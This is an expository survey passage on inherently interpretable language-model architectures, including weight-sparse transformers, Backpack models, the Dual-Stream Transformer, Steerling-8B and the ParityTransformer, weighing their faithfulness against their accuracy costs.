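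The circuits all come from short prompts with a clear right answer, not from these longer texts. Draye and colleagues point out that most research on circuits uses such tasks. Their results don't show whether the circuit behind a summary or a long argument would also be small.

The sparse model also does not show how the original one worked. The most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only 40 to 50 per cent. Among individual edges, the overlap was 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they want training to reorganise the computation. But the low overlap means a company could not sparsify a copy of its model and use the copy's circuits to explain the model its customers use.

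### Making the weights sparse

Sparse attention leaves the rest of the transformer dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) went further and set most of the model's weights (the learned numbers in its matrices, not the attention weights) to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix. They gradually reduced the number kept until about one weight in 1,000 remained in their sparsest models.

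Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of accuracy with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights that connect its parts, a much finer unit than an attention edge. At the same pre-training loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

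The circuit for closing strings has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. A head attends almost equally to every token and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. Its attention heatmap would show nothing of interest, because the information is in the value vectors. Averaging also dilutes the signal in longer inputs. Two brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

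Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. At a fixed model size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but a higher loss. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss, but the researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Longer training also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

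By comparison, Draye and colleagues' method takes little enough compute to use on an existing 7-billion-parameter model. However, its circuits are coarser because they show which heads and edges matter without explaining the dense computation inside each head.

### Sparse feed-forward layers

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept ordinary attention and made the feed-forward layers sparse. Each of these layers has many neurons, but only the k most active ones pass on a signal at each position. This is the fixed top-k rule that Draye and colleagues rejected for attention. It causes fewer problems here because the model is trained with it from the start.

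Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 five-layer models on simple children's stories, varying K and the layers' width. They measured width as M, the number of neurons divided by 256. The final loss closely followed

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Wider layers can therefore offset greater sparsity. Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03, and making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels the increase.

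The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 8 are active at a time. In a test of whether the neurons are interpretable, a language model described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to other texts. Its predictions were 86.6 per cent accurate for the sparse model and 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A dense model of the same width scored 66.7 per cent, so the extra width alone does not explain the gain.

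The sparse model has eight times as many feed-forward neurons as the dense model with the same loss, so making it interpretable requires a larger model but does not reduce accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues note that large language models built from many separate expert networks already expand their feed-forward layers by similar factors. They also acknowledge that their models are too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

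Circuits in the main model were also small. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95 per cent of the predicted word's probability, and the median was 12. Each of these circuits explains only one prediction, which is easier than explaining a whole task.

### Whether a small circuit is a correct one

A search for the smallest circuit can find one that the full model does not use. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiments with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and the advantage was less consistent on the third. The post then tested whether the circuits matched the full model's behaviour.

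One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, instead of "he" or "she". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

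In another circuit, a head attended equally to every word, although the full model relied on that head attending strongly from the last word to the name. The head still worked in the circuit because every value-vector entry the search had kept responded to names. An attention map of the circuit would therefore misrepresent what the head does in the full model.

Many of the circuits also failed on new prompts. The task was to predict the next word in prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". The search used only prompts in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The full model cannot have relied on that shortcut, because it was 81 per cent accurate when both people had the same gender. Of 100 searches, 77 succeeded, but many of those produced circuits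 that nearly always failed on same-gender prompts.

These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse models. The post's author froze the unused parts at zero rather than at their average values, which Gao and colleagues used. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but the author later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. A commenter suggested switching off random or deliberately difficult subsets of the unused parts, so that a circuit could not depend on one way of freezing them.

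*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids some of this problem by studying single weights rather than circuits selected for a task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Draye and colleagues rank heads and edges one at a time instead of searching for the best set, so their circuits are less likely to be accidental combinations of parts. Ranking by average importance over many prompts gave broadly similar results. But for each model, they tried fixing the parts outside the circuit at zero and at their average values, then reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. They also did not test removing the circuit while keeping everything else.

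Draye and colleagues warn that sparse circuits are not complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey Draye co-wrote, similarly estimates that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. The survey also treats human understanding as a separate property that needs user studies or expert evaluation. Draye and colleagues ran no such study, so their evidence shows that there is less to read, not that people understand it better. Gao and colleagues came closer to showing understanding when they used a circuit for nested lists to predict a mistake that the full model then made.

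## Architectures that keep words' contributions separate

Sparse training removes connections, but the vectors that pass through the remaining ones still combine information from many words. Some architectures instead restrict what those vectors may contain. In the strictest design, attention adds up only vectors that each belong to a single word, so the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of one contribution from each word in the text.

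### Backpack language models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give every word k "sense vectors", usually 16. A feed-forward network computes them from the word alone, so the sense vectors of "boring" are the same in every text. To predict the word after position i, the model takes a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

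Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the word at position j, and αₗᵢⱼ is its weight. Each sense has its own attention weights, which cannot be negative and add up to one over the text. The score of a candidate word w is the dot product of oᵢ with that word's output vector e_w:

score of w = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ × (e_w · C(xⱼ)ₗ)

Every term in a Backpack's sum belongs to one sense of one word. The small review classifier had the same kind of sum, but its encoder had already mixed neighbouring words into each vector. In a Backpack, the sense vectors for "film" contain nothing from "boring". The name alludes to bag-of-words models, which also add up context-free vectors but ignore word order.

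Suppose the text is "The nurse said that", and one sense of "nurse" has a weight of 0.6 and a vector that scores 3.0 for "she" and 0.5 for "he". This sense adds 1.8 to the total score for "she" and 0.3 to the total for "he". If everything else adds 1.0 for "she" and 1.2 for "he", the totals are 2.8 and 1.5, which makes "she" about 3.7 times as likely as "he". Without that sense, "he" is about 1.2 times as likely as "she". This calculation is exact because a separate network computes the weights without using the sense vectors.

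Hewitt and colleagues ran this experiment on a trained model, where sense 10 of many stereotyped job titles favoured one pronoun. On simple prompts such as "My CEO said that", they divided the probability of the more likely pronoun by that of the other. The ratio averaged 4.34, where 1 means no bias. Removing sense 10 of the job title lowered it to 2.88, and choosing how much to remove for each job lowered it to 2.16. When they removed an estimated gender direction from the job titles' vectors in an ordinary transformer, the ratio fell only from 7.02 to 6.72.

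The prompts are narrow, but this is better evidence than a heatmap, since changing a sense had the effect its scores suggested. The researchers also replaced the Apple associations in the sense vectors of "MacBook" with HP associations, and the model then wrote about the MacBook as an HP product. They showed only sample texts and did not measure the effect.

### What the exact sum leaves out

In the largest Backpack, a transformer with 124 million parameters computes the weights in the sum from the whole text. This transformer is as hard to interpret as any other of its size, and the sum doesn't show how it arrived at the weights.

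In "The film was not boring", the sense vectors of "not" may add little to any score. Instead, "not" may mainly shift weight between the senses of "boring" and other words. Hewitt and colleagues give negation as a case that the weights could handle. But the result would then appear in the exact sum as a contribution from "boring", and a reader would not learn that "not" had changed the weights.

The sum also cannot be used to predict the effect of deleting a word, because the network then computes new weights for all the others. Deleting "not" could change the prediction a lot, even if "not" contributed almost nothing to the sum. Hewitt and colleagues tested changes to sense vectors, which do not change the weights, but did not test word deletions.

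Hewitt and colleagues point out that in a long text, the weight network could treat the sense vectors as an arbitrary basis, a set of building blocks for any output, if enough of them are independent. With 16 senses per word and vectors of 768 entries, the length used in GPT-2 small, 48 words could supply enough. Some combinations remain out of reach because the weights cannot be negative and have a fixed sum. Hewitt and colleagues use this flexibility to defend the model's expressive power, but it also weakens the explanation, since the weight network might determine the output and use the words only as material.

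The sense vectors are only partly readable. Sense 3 of "pizza" gives its highest scores to words that often come next, such as "cutter", while sense 12 of most words favours related words. But each sense has a score for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, so a list of the top five shows only a small part of it. In a 512-token text, each candidate word's score is also a sum of 8,192 terms. Hewitt and colleagues believe that no architecture, including Backpacks, is inherently interpretable.

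### The price of sense vectors

Hewitt and colleagues trained three Backpacks and three ordinary transformers on the same 52 billion tokens of web text. Each Backpack contains a weight network the same size as the transformer in its row. LAMBADA tests whether a model can use distant context to predict a word, and BLiMP tests grammar. Each cell gives the transformer's result first.

| Parameters (millions) | Perplexity on web text | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | BLiMP accuracy (%) |
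|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 40 | 34.4 / 31.5 | 21.3 / 24.7 | 77.8 / 75.6 |
| 70 / 100 | 24.5 / 23.5 | 29.7 / 31.6 | 80.4 / 76.2 |
| 124 / 170 | 20.2 / 20.1 | 34.9 / 37.5 | 81.9 / 76.3 |

At the largest size, the Backpack needed 37 per cent more parameters to match the transformer's perplexity and took longer to converge. The comparison does not show how a transformer with 170 million parameters would have done.

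Backpacks compared less well with transformers as the models grew. The smallest Backpack's perplexity was 8 per cent lower than the transformer's, but this lead shrank to 4 per cent and then to 0.5, while the deficit in grammar grew from 2.2 to 5.6 points. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate from, and Hewitt and colleagues say it is uncertain whether Backpacks would stay competitive at larger scales.

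Designers can also trade readability for accuracy by giving each word more senses, which adds terms to inspect. In shorter training runs of the middle-sized Backpack, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense per word to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

In their survey of models with built-in interpretability, Gao and colleagues suggest that adding fixed vectors may be too limiting when senses interact non-linearly. The idiom "kick the bucket" is a likely example, since no sense of "kick" or "bucket" has much to do with death unless training stores that meaning in one of them. Many tokens are also fragments of words, which are hard to interpret on their own. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applies the same formula to Chinese characters, and the survey describes the resulting senses as interpretable.

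### Two streams in one transformer

A Backpack keeps words separate by restricting the final sum. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, instead restrict what each layer may write. In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Kerce and Fox split this vector into a token stream and a context stream:

residual stream = token stream + context stream

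The token stream starts as the word's own vector, and the context stream starts at zero. Attention uses both streams to compute its weights, but it takes its value vectors only from the token stream and writes its output back there. The feed-forward layers read both streams and write only to the context stream.

Feed-forward outputs therefore never enter a value vector. If we hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, the token stream is a linear combination of the original word vectors, so its contribution to the output score can be divided among those words, much as in a Backpack. Feed-forward layers combine words non-linearly, so the context stream's contribution can't be divided this way. The context stream can also influence other positions by changing the attention weights.

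In a stricter version, the token stream never changes, and both kinds of layer write to the context stream. Attention therefore moves unmixed word vectors in every layer, so each weight applies to the word shown with it. This avoids the encoder problem that made heatmaps less reliable in recurrent classifiers, but only for the content that attention moves.

Kerce and Fox also control how much the attention heads can mix. They compare four kinds of projection, the step that transforms vectors before or after the weighted sum. The parameter counts are for vectors of 512 entries shared among eight heads:

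- **Identity** leaves the vectors unchanged and needs no parameters.
- **Independent** mixing transforms each head's 64 entries separately, with 32,768 parameters in all.
- **Kronecker** mixing lets heads exchange whole vectors, scaled by one number for each pair of heads. It has 64 parameters.
- **Dense** mixing lets every entry affect every other, as in a standard transformer, with 262,144 parameters.

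For example, if two heads hold the vectors (2, 1) and (0, 4), Kronecker mixing with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives (2, 3). A researcher can show all the mixing weights among eight heads in an eight-by-eight table.

Kerce and Fox describe the four kinds as a hierarchy in which each can approximate the ones before it, but this is not true of a single projection. Kronecker mixing can move content between heads, which independent mixing cannot, but it must scale all of a head's entries equally. It therefore cannot double one entry of a head and leave the rest alone, as independent mixing can.

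### What separation costs in small models

The researchers trained small models on grade-school teaching materials. The first three columns come from Kerce and Fox, and the last converts the change in loss into perplexity:

| Attention mixing / feed-forward mixing | Validation loss | Increase in loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense / dense | 2.42 | – | – |
| Kronecker / dense | 2.48 | 2.5% | 6% |
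| Independent / dense | 2.50 | 3.3% | 8% |
| Independent / independent | 2.62 | 7.9% | 22% |

The effect on predictions is larger than the loss percentages suggest, because perplexity grows exponentially with loss. Restricting the feed-forward layers increased the loss more than restricting attention did.

Even the dense model in this table has two streams. In a separate comparison with Kronecker attention, splitting the streams raised the loss by about 3 per cent, from 2.58 to 2.67, or to 2.66 with the token stream frozen. If these increases add up, the recommended Kronecker design has a loss roughly 6 per cent above an ordinary transformer's, rather than 2.5 per cent.

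These figures are less certain than they look. In the mixing experiment, a six-head model with Kronecker attention and dense feed-forward layers has a loss of 2.48. What appears to be the same configuration has a loss of 2.84 in an experiment on the number of heads. This difference of 0.36 is six times the increase in loss from Kronecker mixing. The paper also gives the models' size as both 23 million and 29 million parameters, and reports identical mixing results for the updated and the frozen token stream.

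Kerce and Fox tested whether the streams do different jobs by removing one at a time from a trained model. Setting the token stream to zero raised the loss by 36 per cent, while removing the context stream raised it by 9.5 per cent. Replacing the token stream with random word vectors raised the loss by 28 per cent, less than setting it to zero. Kerce and Fox nevertheless write that random vectors did more damage than zeros, and use this to argue that the model relies on specific learned structure. The 28 per cent increase still suggests that it matters which words the stream contains.

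Another test multiplied the attention scores by up to 16 before the softmax. In "boring predictable film", this raises the weight of "boring" from 0.53 to 0.998, so attention almost selects a single word. The loss rose by 16 per cent with Kronecker attention, 27 per cent with independent attention and 20 per cent with dense attention. These increases correspond to a perplexity 35 to 67 per cent higher, so soft averaging does matter, although Kerce and Fox infer that the models learn discrete algorithms that do not depend on it. The loss also rose less in the dense model than in the independent one, so the models' robustness to this change does not come from separating the heads.

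Heads did become easier to label. The best head with independent attention put its largest weight on the word a pronoun refers to in 48.3 per cent of cases. In the dense model, the task was spread across heads that each did so in 25 to 30 per cent of cases. These results show what a head tends to do, but Kerce and Fox did not test faithfulness directly by deleting words or attention edges in order of weight. Their design can also include Qiu and colleagues' output gates, though the main experiments did not use them.

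### Steerling-8B

Kerce and Fox warn that the drawbacks of their design may grow in larger models trained on more varied text. Gao and colleagues write that researchers have tested most designs with built-in interpretability only at small or moderate scale. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, is an exception. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained it.

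Steerling-8B adds a concept layer between the transformer and the output layer. The concept layer represents the text as a sum of vectors for human-understandable concepts, plus components for information that the named concepts do not cover. Because the output layer is linear, each word's score splits exactly into the contributions of these parts. If a concept has a strength of 0.8 and its vector scores 2.5 for "hospital", it adds 2.0 to that word's score. Strengthening or suppressing the concept changes this contribution directly.

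Training such a layer requires labels. Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas, which extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and then labelled more than a trillion tokens. Steerling-8B is therefore trained with supervision that ordinary language models don't get.

The exact split in Steerling-8B is by concept rather than by word. To find which words activated a concept, a researcher still has to trace them through an ordinary stack of attention and feed-forward layers. The change that makes the model more interpretable is mostly outside attention. Its unusual attention mask is meant to let it predict several tokens at once.

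Steerling-8B makes it easier to measure a word's effect. It is a masked diffusion model, trained to restore text in which a random share of the tokens is masked. Because its training includes masked text, a researcher can replace a word such as "boring" with a mask without creating the unusual input that distorts ordinary deletion tests. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar achieved something similar by fine-tuning classifiers on masked texts.

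### Whether the offset stays fixed

To measure the penalty for adding the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues trained masked diffusion models and ordinary next-token models with and without it, over three orders of magnitude of compute. They report that the layer shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed offset for each type of model, and conclude that the penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale.

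This is the most direct evidence so far on whether the performance penalty grows, because each comparison changes the concept layer within one type of model. But a fixed shift in an exponent produces a difference in loss that varies with compute. If a quantity grows with compute raised to some power, lowering that power by 0.01 makes the quantity 7 per cent smaller after a thousandfold increase in compute. The conclusion depends on how small the shift is and which exponent it changes.

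The layer's size is less of a concern. It accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model, and Madsen and colleagues estimate that the same design would take up less than 1 per cent of the largest current models. Small-scale runs predicted Steerling-8B's validation loss to within 0.11. This is useful, but an error of that size corresponds to about 12 per cent in perplexity, which is more than Kronecker mixing adds.

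After 1.35 trillion tokens of training, Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times more compute. This shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful. The comparison does not isolate the layer's effect on scores, because the models also differ in training data and methods, and Steerling-8B's lower compute may explain some of the gap.

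Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models scored better on their interpretability measures, predicting concepts more accurately and routing more of each prediction through those concepts. Guide Labs trained the models, chose the measures and ran the tests, so these results need independent checks, especially the claim that larger models become easier to understand.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) report an outside test of Steerling-8B in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They measured how the vector behind the model's predictions responds to small changes in the input, then checked how much of this response the most active concepts could account for. Their scale runs from 0, where the concepts account for all of the response, to 1, where they account for none.

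The score fell below 0.1 with about 500 concepts, or 1.5 per cent of the supervised ones. In a related test, the written reasoning of the language model Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8, so Steerling-8B's concepts seem much more closely tied to its predictions. Some of the fall is automatic, because adding concepts can only increase the share they account for. A comparison with 500 random directions would show how much of the fall is due to the concepts.

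A list of 500 concepts is still too long for a person to read. When Barbiero and colleagues kept only the 16 most active concepts, predictions depended on those alone but got worse.

### An interpretable part and an unexplained remainder

Barbiero and colleagues go further than Guide Labs and call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". Their theory, the Standard Interpretable Model, starts from a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. A model must use each concept as the user does, base its prediction only on those concepts, and combine them in a way the user can follow, such as a weighted sum.

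They accept that these requirements can lose information. If a text contains more evidence about the next word than its concepts do, a model restricted to the concepts will predict worse. Their solution is to add a second, unrestricted part:

output score = interpretable part (concepts) + remainder (whole text)

The remainder must not affect how the interpretable part is trained, so that switching off the remainder leaves the same model that training on concepts alone would have produced. Changing a concept must also change the full score and the interpretable part's score by the same amount. Suppose the interpretable part gives "film" a score of 1.5 and the remainder adds 2.0. If removing a concept lowers the interpretable part's score to 1.0, the total must fall from 3.5 to 3.0. The concept then correctly explains the 0.5 difference, but the 2.0 from the remainder is still unexplained.

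The researchers tested the idea on small GPT-2-style models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. A model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding a remainder closed most of this gap, and their design had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models they compared.

With the remainder switched off, perplexity returned to about the level of the concept-only model. A tenfold difference in perplexity is a difference of 2.3 in loss, over ten times the increase from fully independent mixing in the Dual-Stream Transformer. The accuracy therefore comes largely from the remainder, which has no explanation. This falls short of the abstract's claim that such models match opaque ones "without making any compromise on interpretability". The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a designer can preserve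 a working interpretable part inside a more accurate model.

That is still useful for control. Changing a concept affected the next-word probabilities about twice as much in their design as in a model with an unrestricted remainder. A small imitation of Steerling had the weakest effect, but the comparison is not quite fair because its interventions had to pass through most of the transformer before reaching the output.

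### The ParityTransformer

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes the ParityTransformer, which has a bottleneck at every layer instead of a concept layer at the end. Before each feed-forward layer, it replaces the incoming vector with a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. The feed-forward layer receives nothing else, so it cannot use information that the features leave out. Researchers have to work out what these features mean after training, whereas Steerling's concepts have names from the start.

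Storing and loading a learned direction for every feature would take too much memory and time. The ParityTransformer instead computes each direction from the feature's number, written in binary. Each entry of the direction is assigned certain bits of that number, and is positive if they contain an even number of ones and negative otherwise. Suppose a direction has four entries, which are assigned no bits, the first bit, the second bit and both bits. The feature numbered 10 in binary then gets the signs (+, −, +, −), and 11 gets (+, −, −, +). These directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, but Mack and colleagues prove a limit on it. For vectors of 1,024 entries, the cosine between any two directions is at most about 0.06.

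They then measured how much more training the restricted models needed to reach about the same loss as ordinary ones. The last column multiplies the two overheads:

| Parameters | Tokens, ordinary / Parity | Extra tokens | Extra time per token | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million | 2.13 billion / 20 billion | 9.4× | 1.47× | about 14× |
| 1.3 billion | 3.0 billion / 20 billion | 6.7× | 1.22× | about 8× |

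The overhead is much lower than the 100 to 1,000 times that weight-sparse transformers need. It was smaller in the larger model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Mack and colleagues estimate an overhead of 8 to 14 times for 1.3 billion parameters, but the upper figure matches the smaller model's overhead.

The ParityTransformer reportedly matches or beats ordinary models on every ability tested. However, the ordinary models stopped training early so that their losses would match the ParityTransformer's, which makes similar scores unsurprising. The result shows that the restricted models can reach this level, but the ordinary ones would have done better with the same amount of training.

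To test interpretability, the researchers compared the built-in features with those from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a finished model's activity into features. On three tasks, such as choosing a pronoun, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to the built-in features than to the autoencoder features. The built-in features were also slightly better at detecting properties of the text (0.802 against 0.786 and 0.769 for two kinds of autoencoder). But they scored lower on how well a language model could describe what each feature responds to (0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891), even though they are part of the model's real computation.

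In early experiments, Mack and colleagues also put the bottleneck before the attention layers. The loss was similar, but the features were qualitatively less interpretable, so they restricted only the feed-forward layers. They explain that researchers know less about how to break attention down into simple parts. The ParityTransformer therefore keeps ordinary attention, which can still mix information from many words before it reaches the feed-forward layers.
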